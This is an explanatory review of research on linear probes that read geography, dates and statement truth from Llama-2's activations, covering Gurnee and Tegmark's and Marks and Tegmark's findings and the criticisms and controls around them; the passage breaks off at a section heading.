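# Linear representations of space, time and truth in Llama-2: the findings and the dispute over world models

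## What was claimed about Llama-2, and how a linear probe works

In October 2023, two papers reported that simple arithmetic on the internal state of Llama-2, a large language model Meta released that July, recovers facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT ran the model on the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and on news headlines. They then used a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network to estimate where a place is, or the year a person died or a work appeared. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks of Northeastern University and Tegmark used short factual sentences, and concluded that in large enough models one fixed combination of those numbers separates true statements from false ones. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2024, the first at the International Conference on Learning Representations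 (ICLR) and the second at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

Gurnee announced the geographical result on 4 October 2023 as "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2", in a thread that the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces. That month, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They weakened the claim in the published ICLR abstract, writing that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model", a term with no settled meaning.

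Critics mostly accept the measurements but dispute what follows from them. Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, replied that nobody needs a large language model to learn that Dallas and Austin appear in the same sentences about Texas, and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from word statistics since at least 2009. Ernest Davis, his co-author on an earlier book, noticed that the published map places a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis offered "very long odds" that Llama-2 does not use those positions when asked for a distance. On truth, the worry is that the direction tracks something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish the two with their simple, uncontroversial statements.

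### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Given a stretch of text, Llama-2 computes a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) trained the model on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text and released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). This training used only the next token as its target, with no separate labels for latitude, date or truth. Even so, Touvron and colleagues remarked on a "temporal organization of knowledge" in the models three months before the MIT result appeared.

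The Llama-2 models are old and weak by the standards of 2026. Researchers still use them because Meta published the weights, so anyone can run the models and record every number inside them.

The tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary often don't match units of meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without, so the model has to combine information across tokens to represent anything about Hawaii.

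The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to the list, number by number. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In the two Llama-2 papers, an activation is the residual stream for one token at one layer. It contains 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

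Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and writes back a fixed pattern scaled by that number. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has slots.

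Elhage and colleagues also point out that no individual slot is special, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. This is a good reason to look for latitude in a combination of slots rather than in a single slot such as 1,207.

The probe reads the last token of a name because Llama-2 processes text from left to right, and each token can draw only on what came before it. After "Space", the next word could be "Jam" or "Station", so the model cannot connect the name to Seattle until it has seen "Needle". Earlier work reviewed by Feucht and colleagues had located facts about the Space Needle at the last token of the name. Feucht and colleagues found that the last token of a name quickly loses information about its own spelling and the tokens before it, apparently because the model overwrites the separate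 tokens with a representation of the whole name.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the start of this process in the 7-billion-parameter model, using ordinary words that they had artificially split in two. In the second of the 32 layers, attention sends a weak signal from the first fragment to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last fragment's own embedding. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the last token usually decodes as the full word after three to five layers, but that for 23% of multi-token words it never does.

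### Fitting and scoring a probe

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values, fitted to examples with known answers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the general method, in which the researcher trains a much smaller model on the internal states of a frozen language model.

For places, the procedure starts with a long list of names. The researcher runs the model on each one, stores the activation of the last token at a chosen layer, and writes the true latitude and longitude beside it. The n activations, each d numbers long, form a table A with n rows and d columns. The labels form a table Y, with two columns for a position or one for a year. Ridge regression then looks for the weights W that bring AW close to Y without growing large:

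Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error on the examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. A probe with thousands of weights per target can match its training labels by fitting chance patterns in the data, and the penalty limits this. For example, suppose a probe uses a single activation value, which is 1 for a town at latitude 20 and 2 for a town at latitude 40. With λ = 0, the best weight is 20, which fits both latitudes exactly; with λ = 5, it drops to 10. In practice, researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that predicts best on data they left out of the fit.

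Researchers then fix the probe's weights and apply them to names that were not used in training. Only this test counts as evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark included the artist's name with many song titles, so they kept all of an artist's songs together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could have dated a test song using an artist's name that also appeared in the training set.

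A toy case shows the arithmetic. Imagine a residual stream of two numbers and a fit that has produced latitude weights of 10 and −20. A place with activation (2, −1) gets 2 × 10 + (−1) × (−20) = 40, or 40 degrees north. Another pair of weights, −40 and −6, reads longitude off the same activation: 2 × (−40) + (−1) × (−6) = −74, or 74 degrees west, which puts the place near New York. (Real probes may also add a constant.)

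The pair (10, −20) is a direction in the space of activations. Shifting an activation along this direction changes the latitude reading, while shifting it at right angles does not. For example, the activation (4, 0) also gives 40 degrees. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, the researcher calculates the sum in the same way and adds a cut-off, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. If the probe predicts well on items that were not used to fit it, the property is linearly decodable.

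The usual score for numerical targets is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. On new data the score can go below 0. Rank correlation ignores distances and asks only whether the predictions come in the right order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose three towns lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and the probe puts them at 20, 30 and 40. The order is right, so the rank correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 200 against a total variation of 800, so R² is 0.75. A probe can get the ordering right on a map that it has badly squashed.

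Principal components are another way to look at the same activations, and they don't use labels. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Marks and Tegmark used the top two to plot 5,120-dimensional activations in two dimensions. If true and false statements form separate clusters in such a plot, the separation is not the result of fitting a probe to the labels.

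### What to compare a score with

A probe's good score is weak evidence by itself. Belinkov cites studies in which probes recovered a surprising amount of information from untrained networks with random weights. A probe may also memorise its training examples. One check, called a control task, is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe still fits them. Linear probes generally do badly on this task, while more flexible probes often succeed, which is a large part of the case for using linear probes.

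The most important comparison for the dispute over Llama-2 is with static word embeddings. A static word embedding is a single vector for each word, learned from which other words tend to occur near it. The vector is the same in every context, so "Jordan" the country and "Jordan" the basketball player share one. These embeddings also have some linear structure. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

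Such regularities hold better on some tests than on others. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. If a probe on static embeddings can place cities about as well as a probe on Llama-2, then word associations are enough to explain the map.

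### Directions, and the difference between present and used

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. The strong form covers every feature the network uses, and the weak form covers only some. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the informal version. Both October 2023 papers have become standard evidence for the hypothesis, and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites them side by side.

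Lee and colleagues are less comfortable with the hypothesis. They point to counterexamples to the strong form, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They find the weak form almost impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and its defenders can always reply that a failed case is not one of them. They propose limiting each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. By that standard, a latitude direction in Llama-2 is not evidence for a truth direction in the same model.

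The word "direction" is also ambiguous. It can mean the weights that read a property from an activation, or the displacement that moves an activation from one value of the property to another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish the two in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Both are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when activations are rescaled. In the toy model, if the first activation number is doubled everywhere, the activation (2, −1) becomes (4, −1), and the latitude weights have to change from (10, −20) to (5, −20) to keep giving 40. The first component of any displacement between two places doubles, while the first reading weight halves. So the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one to add to an activation to change that property, and success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

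The standard caution about probes is that they show what information an activation contains, not whether the model uses it, because fitting a probe doesn't involve the model's output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. In the simplest network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When that network was trained on the same amount of ordinary text instead, the probe was right 82.4% of the time.

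Much of that information came from the word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random embeddings instead of pretrained ones, accuracy in a related experiment fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The logical point applies to Llama-2 even though the numbers don't, since their probe was a small neural network and their models were far smaller than Llama-2.

To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes as the new value would predict. Gurnee and Tegmark cite Ravichander's result as a caution about their own probes, and they ran a few interventions on single neurons. They "conjecture, but do not show" that the directions they found belong to a causal world model that Llama-2 uses for inference and prediction.

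## The case that Llama-2 holds a map and a timeline

The evidence for a map and a timeline in Llama-2 starts with six lists, which together contain 186,669 names and headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark chose lists that differed widely in scale, from the whole world to one city and from three thousand years to a single decade. They also mixed several kinds of things within each list, because a probe that worked only for towns, or only for songs, would be weak evidence that the model represents place or date in general.

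### Six lists of places and dates

The largest list has 39,585 places around the world, including towns, lakes and well-known buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark took them from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and kept a place only if its English article had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. This roughly filtered out places that Llama-2 was unlikely to have learned about. It also biases the list towards the English-speaking world, and the list has far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country.

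For the United States they collected 29,997 names, adding colleges, counties, cities and zip codes, all in the 48 contiguous states or Washington, D.C. Many American places share a name (there are 31 Washington Counties), so they dropped duplicates unless one place had at least twice the population of its nearest namesake. For New York they removed a large number of buoys, and the list has 19,838 points of interest tracked by the city government, such as schools, churches and public housing.

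The lists for time are 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, 31,321 songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. To get headlines about events with a date, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those from the front part of the print edition and five news desks, and removed any with a question mark. One of the headlines is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". Anyone who remembers 2020 can date it, which suggests the kind of information a probe needs to pick up from this list.

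Many New York entries are buildings within one complex, such as LaGuardia airport, so Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a complex's entries in either the training set or the test set, as they did with each artist's works. A place's name can also reveal its location. About a quarter of the world places originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", and a probe on the last token would have been reading the word "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote such names as "Iowa's Dallas County", which moved the state's name away from the last token, but attention can still carry it forward from earlier in the text.

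Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much can be predicted from the names alone, without a language model. Garg reduced each name to counts of its two-, three- and four-character sequences, fitted several kinds of predictor to the original training items, and scored the best one on the original test items. The table compares that predictor's R² with the R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, which they fitted to activations 60% of the way through each model.

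| List | Items | Llama-2 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

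Spelling is surprisingly informative, but the probes do much better on most of the lists. Spelling explains 61% of the variance in world positions, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model explains about three-quarters of the rest. On artworks, spelling is nearly useless, while the probe reaches an R² of 0.885.

New York is the one dataset that gives no good evidence of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a low score there because most of the entries are obscure, and they took the rise from 0.237 to 0.359 in the larger model as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. But Garg gets 0.33 from spelling, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so borough names and numbers in the entries could account for the larger model's whole score.

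Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, refitted two of the probes on the 7-billion-parameter model and got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for historical figures, almost exactly the published values. On a slightly easier subset of the places, half of the predictions fall within about 760 km of the true location, which is usually close enough to distinguish Spain from Poland but too coarse to distinguish Lyon from Paris. For historical figures, the median error is 95 years over a range of nearly 2,800.

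### Layers, model size and nonlinear probes

In all three model sizes, the probe's score climbs smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found the same rise and plateau in the 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of probe. The pattern fits earlier research on factual recall, which found that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about a name. It is also evidence against the idea that the probe mostly reads the last fragment of the name, since that information is present from the start and wouldn't need sixteen layers to build up.

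Larger models do better on every list. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) repeated the world-places experiment on many other model families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT, holding out 20% of the places for testing. Accuracy rose steadily with size across the families, and even tiny models produced a rough but recognizable world map.

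Larger models may score better only because their activations are wider, which gives a probe more numbers to work with. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation to a copy of itself. The scores fell slightly, so width alone does not explain the gain. But a copy adds no new information, so the test rules out only the simplest version of this explanation.

Barenholtz provides a better control by comparing Llama-2-7B with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model from an open family trained on different text. At full width, Llama-2 scores 0.88 for both latitude and longitude, and Pythia scores 0.76 and 0.79. Reducing both sets of activations to 300 principal components lowers the scores only slightly, to 0.86 and 0.87 for Llama-2 and 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia. The number of inputs to the probe therefore doesn't explain the gap between the models, but this comparison can't separate the effect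 of Llama-2's size from that of its training text.

Error falls on every continent as models grow, but Godey and colleagues found that it is more unequal across countries in larger models than in small ones. In the Pythia models, errors are higher in the Southern Hemisphere and lower for countries whose names appear often in a sample of Pythia's training text. A place's population makes no difference to how accurately the probe locates it.

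Gurnee and Tegmark also wanted to know whether the linear form of the probe was holding it back. Most earlier evidence for linear representations concerned yes-or-no properties, and position and date are continuous. They therefore trained a small neural network with 256 neurons on the same activations:

ŷ = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the activation, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are fitted parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which lets the probe fit nonlinear relationships. If the model stored latitude nonlinearly, this probe should predict it clearly better than a linear one.

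The nonlinear probe gains at most 0.02 in R² over the linear probe on any list at any model size. On world places with the largest model, it scores 0.926 against 0.911. It does worse on New York (0.312 against 0.359) and much worse on headlines with the smallest model (0.467 against 0.564), presumably because a more flexible probe fits more of the noise in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark call this strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The result supports the second, more careful claim, since a linear probe recovers nearly all the information this nonlinear probe does, whatever the model itself does with it.

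### The effect of the prompt

In the basic experiment, the input is only a name. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried putting text before the name, such as a question asking for the place's latitude and longitude or the book's release date. Adding a question, or a hint that the place was in the United States or New York, made little or no difference.

The probe seems to read something Llama-2 computes for a place by default. When the model reaches the end of "Lake of the Ozarks", any question about the lake may still follow, so training should favor placing generally useful facts at the name itself.

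Putting ten random tokens in front of the name, however, lowered the scores by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals also lowered the scores, probably because it breaks the names into unfamiliar fragments, but the drop was smaller. Their description of the representations as "fairly robust" to prompting therefore holds for sensible prompts. For headlines, probing on a full stop added after the headline clearly worked better than probing on its last word. The model may collect a summary of the sentence at the full stop.

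### A latitude probe without a map

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the most serious objection in the paper. Even if Llama-2 had no spatial representation, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could still read latitude from those features very well. They expect that Llama-2 does have such country features.

Take a model with three such features, for Finland, Italy and Kenya. Every Finnish town has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Italian town (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan town (0, 0, 1). The central latitudes of the three countries are about 64, 43 and 1 degrees north, so give the probe the weights (64, 43, 1). It then assigns each town the latitude of the middle of its country:

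| Town | True latitude | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Oulu | 65 | 64 |
| Helsinki | 60 | 64 |
| Milan | 45 | 43 |
| Palermo | 38 | 43 |
| Nairobi | −1 | 1 |
| Mombasa | −4 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 75 and the total variation is about 4,443, so R² is 0.98. An ordinary test set would not expose the trick, because a new Finnish town also has the activation (1, 0, 0).

Yet this model contains no geography. Its three country vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in them places Italy between Finland and Kenya. If Finland were on the equator and Kenya in the Arctic, a probe with the weights (1, 43, 64) would fit their latitudes just as well. All the spatial information came from the latitudes the researcher supplied.

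Barenholtz calculated how well labels alone predict the real data. Predicting each test place from the average coordinates of the training places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, both higher than the 0.911 for the largest Llama-2 model. For historical figures, the century of death alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because nearly all the variation over such a long period is between centuries. A high R² on these two lists therefore can't distinguish a map or a timeline from a good set of labels.

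The largest model's R² of 0.864 on the US list seems harder to attribute to country labels, since every place on the list is in the same country. But state labels could help a probe predict location there, as country labels do on the world list.

### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Country labels don't help a probe predict latitudes in a country missing from its training data. If we remove Italy from the toy data and refit the probe with a constant term and a very light penalty on the weights, the constant is 32.5 and the weights are +31.5 for Finland, −31.5 for Kenya and 0 for Italy. The probe then predicts 32.5 for every Italian town, halfway between its values for the other two countries. If the model had a real latitude direction, the probe could have learned it from Finland and Kenya and applied it to Italy.

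Gurnee and Tegmark ran this block hold-out on Llama-2, leaving out one country at a time from the world list and doing the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries of death, decades of release and years of headlines. They scored the results by proximity error, which for a given town is the share of all predicted positions that lie closer to the town's true position than its own prediction does. This measure adjusts for how crowded a region is, since a 500 km error matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. A perfect score is 0, and shuffled predictions would average 0.5.

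| Block left out | 7B, in training | 7B, left out | 70B, in training | 70B, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (artworks) | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (headlines) | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

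The error more than doubles for countries, though it stays far below 0.5, and barely changes for centuries. For New York boroughs, it ends up close to chance, which agrees with the spelling result.

An error of 0.164 is less impressive than the comparison with 0.5 suggests. In the toy model, leaving out each of the three countries in turn gives an average proximity error of about 0.22, even though the model contains no geometry. The useful comparison is with a probe that puts every unseen country at the average of the rest. That probe would also score below 0.5, because a guess in the middle of the map is closer to the true location than many predictions for places on the far side.

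The probe's predicted positions for the left-out countries and states are better evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted them and found that each tends to lie in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place. If the model encoded only which country a place is in, the probe would put every unseen country in the same default spot. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the model represents how places lie relative to one another, and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

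They call this weak evidence, and one more feature in the toy model shows why. Add a fourth number to each activation, equal to 1 for any place in Europe and 0 elsewhere. A probe fitted only to Finland and Kenya now gets weights of +21 for Finland, +21 for Europe and −21 for Kenya, with a constant of 22. Finland comes out at 21 + 21 + 22 = 64 and Kenya at −21 + 22 = 1, as they should. An unseen European country gets 21 + 22 = 43. Norway, whose center is at about 62 degrees, therefore lands well to the north of the halfway point between Finland and Kenya, and well short of its true position. (Italy also gets 43, which happens to be right.)

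A probe can use yes-or-no labels alone to place a country it wasn't trained on in the right direction but at the wrong distance, as long as some of the labels cover more than one country. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such features would explain their result. Leaving whole continents out of the probes' training data is a harder test, and Barenholtz found that the probes fail it.

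Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem either. From the smallest model to the largest, the error is 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164 on left-out countries, and 0.192, 0.189 and 0.188 on left-out states. The largest model is clearly better on US places when their state is in the training data. If that gain came from a more accurate map of the country, it should have carried over to unseen states.

The timeline does much better on its test than the map. But a left-out century usually has other centuries before and after it, and a probe can interpolate between them using anything that changes gradually over time. Fashions in names are one candidate, since Garg predicted year of death from the spelling of names with an R² of 0.60.

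### Lakes, towns and principal components

A related worry is that the model might have separate latitude directions for towns and lakes, which the probe adds up. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one kind of entity at a time, except those that make up most of a list, such as populated places and songs. With the largest model, proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on world places and from 0.173 to 0.203 on US places, but stayed at 0.149 on historical figures.

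Artworks were the exception: their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the unseen kind of work in roughly the right order. It apparently shifted the dates as a group, because books, films and songs are spread differently over the decades. The error for headlines also rose, from 0.144 to 0.219.

On the whole, the probes decode position in much the same way for different kinds of place, which supports a shared code. This doesn't answer the objection about labels, because a Finnish lake and a Finnish town would share the label "Finland".

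The last check concerns the size of the probe. An ordinary probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights for latitude alone, which leaves a lot of room for memorizing. Gurnee and Tegmark projected the activations onto their largest principal components and fitted probes to those, using between a hundred and a thousand times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation rose quickly and R² rose much more slowly. A probe with few weights could put places in about the right order, but it needed more weights to give their coordinates accurately.

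Gurnee and Tegmark interpret this gap as they do the hold-out result. On their reading, position must account for enough of the variation among activations to appear in the top dozen components, and the additional weights convert it to degrees or years. One or two components are not enough because the first several mostly separate different kinds of entity. But rank correlation can be high even when positions are imprecise. Components that only separated Europe from Africa would also put most places in the right order from north to south.

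### The conjecture of a mesh

Gurnee and Tegmark end by conjecturing that the model has a "discretized hierarchical mesh", something between labels and a pair of coordinates. The mesh would be a set of reference points at several scales, and the model would represent each place as a blend of the nearest points at each scale.

Suppose that at one scale the model has reference points at latitudes 40 and 44. It would represent a town at latitude 41 as a weighted combination of the two, with weight 0.75 on the southern point and 0.25 on the northern one, since 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 44 = 41. A linear probe whose weights are the latitudes of the reference points would then output 41. Gurnee and Tegmark think that the model can and does combine its reference points as the probe would. They have only indirect evidence that it does, mainly single neurons that respond to place or date. They expect larger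 models to have more reference points and finer scales, down to the neighborhoods of a city.

Blending distinguishes a mesh from a set of labels. Two towns on either side of a border would share most of their reference points in similar proportions, so their activations would be close together. With pure country labels, their activations would be as far apart as those of Helsinki and Nairobi. A mesh with a single scale and no blending would be a set of country labels.

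Later experiments support part of this picture. The forum post *There is a globe in your LLM* used the same world list with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, and reports a linear probe for three-dimensional coordinates on a globe. The average error on test places was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. If the activations contained only latitude and longitude, a linear probe could read only weighted sums of the two. The three-dimensional coordinates are not such sums, since the distance from the plane of the equator, for instance, depends on the sine of the latitude.

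That figure excludes some 7,000 places for which the model had named the wrong country. Excluding them makes the score look better, but there is an argument for it, since Gurnee and Tegmark regard names the model never learned as contamination in their data.

Modell studied Llama-2-7B more systematically, using the lists of US places and artworks. The method searches for the smooth functions of position that a linear probe can predict best, instead of choosing latitude as the target in advance. For US places, the most predictable function scored higher than either latitude or longitude. For artworks, it was close to the year of release itself.

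Modell then rotated the top 32 functions of position to make each one as concentrated as possible, and many of them ended up concentrated on single US states. Rotating the top five functions of time in the same way roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A mesh would have state-sized features at one of its scales, but plain state labels would also look like this, and the rotation favors concentrated features by design. It is hard to judge from these functions how much the features blend, because the method requires the functions to be smooth.

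Gurnee and Tegmark suggest looking at saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If a map exists, separate features for individual places may come to form a coherent geometry, either at a particular point in training or gradually.

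## The case that Llama-2 has a direction for truth

A model could store a latitude or date with the name of the thing it describes and look it up. But truth is a property of a whole statement, so a model has to combine the parts of "Toronto is in Canada" before it can represent whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark set out to show that Llama-2 does this, and that it represents truth along the same direction whether a statement is about cities, Spanish words or numbers.

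### What counts as true, and why earlier probes left doubt

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean whether a declarative statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", is factually correct. They exclude three things that other researchers had studied as truth: questions followed by answers, which are not statements; dishonest opinions ("I like that plan"), which are a matter of deception rather than fact; and wrong answers that the prompt asked for, which show only that the model followed an instruction. They also wanted simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements, so that a failed probe would not just reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

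Several groups had already built truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to estimate from a model's activations how likely a statement was to be true. It did well even on topics left out of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this probe for LLaMA 30b, a predecessor of Llama-2, and tested it by negating scientific statements such as "The earth orbits the sun."

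Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in sentences without "not".

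The other well-known method uses no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from pairs of opposite statements, x⁺ and x⁻, one of which must be true. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimizes this loss averaged over the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

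The first term penalizes a probe whose two outputs don't add up to 1. The second stops it from outputting 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.97 for the true member of each pair and 0.03 for the false one has a loss of 0.0009.

A probe that gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every sentence with "not" in it also satisfies the CCS training objective. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the mean activation of each kind of sentence. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on LLaMA 30b with the same precaution, the probe still separated plain sentences from negated ones, with average outputs of 0.968 and 0.035 at the last layer. Across their runs its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and it can't fall below 50% because the researcher picks whichever labelling of the two sides scores better. In the original experiments, CCS reached only about 62% on GPT-J, the one model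 of the six that is built like Llama-2, compared with 78% for a probe trained with labels.

### The true/false datasets

Marks and Tegmark thought messy data might be part of the problem, so they built single-topic sets of statements from fixed templates. They kept three more varied sets from earlier work for testing. A final set contains no factual statements.

| Dataset | Example or template | Label | Items |
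|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False | 1,496 |
| Cities, negated | The city of Paris is not in France. | False | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | False | 354 |
| Translations, negated | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | True | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | True | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. | False | 1,980 |
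| City conjunctions | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. | Mixed | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | It is the case either that [statement 1] or that [statement 2]. | Mixed | 1,500 |
| Companies (uncurated) | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. | True | 1,200 |
| Common claims (uncurated) | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable. | True | 4,450 |
| Factual recall (uncurated) | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. | True | 31,960 |
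| Likely text | Generated text with a likely or unlikely last token | None | 10,000 |

The city set has one true and one false statement for each city with more than 500,000 people. Marks and Tegmark drew the countries in the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise statements ending in "China" would have been true more often than not, and a probe could have scored well from the last word alone. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted any word with more than one plausible meaning. The comparisons use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 numbers and 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs.

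Each half of a conjunction is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so both are true half the time. Each half of a disjunction is true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so both are false half the time.

The uncurated datasets are much messier. GPT-3 wrote the common claims and people labelled them. One claim labelled false is "Contrary to popular belief, the platypuses are not venomous". It is unclear how a model should judge that statement or the one about tomatoes.

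### Telling truth from probability

Llama-2 was trained to predict likely text, so a direction that appears to represent truth might instead represent probability. The two are very hard to tell apart on plain statements. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to it, and found 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

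Negation reverses the correlation between probability and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France the most probable country, which makes the statement false. The correlation is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked probability after training on the plain statements would therefore tend to misclassify the negated ones, much as the probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's test did.

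Negation is also a test of whether the model has computed anything like truth. Suppose an activation held just two numbers, one for whether the city and the country go together (1 or −1) and one for whether the sentence contains "not" (1 or 0). The true statements would be (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the false ones (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair adds up to (0, 1), so any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same total over the true statements as over the false ones. It therefore can't score both true statements higher than both false ones. If one linear probe works on both plain and negated statements, the model itself must have combined the association and the "not".

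In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason why next-token training would lead a model to represent truth linearly. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two kinds of text can predict the next statement more accurately. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It memorized individual facts within a few training steps, and much later began to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. Experiments on pretrained language models supported these findings, though the one-layer model shows only one way a truth direction could arise.

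### Finding the place to look

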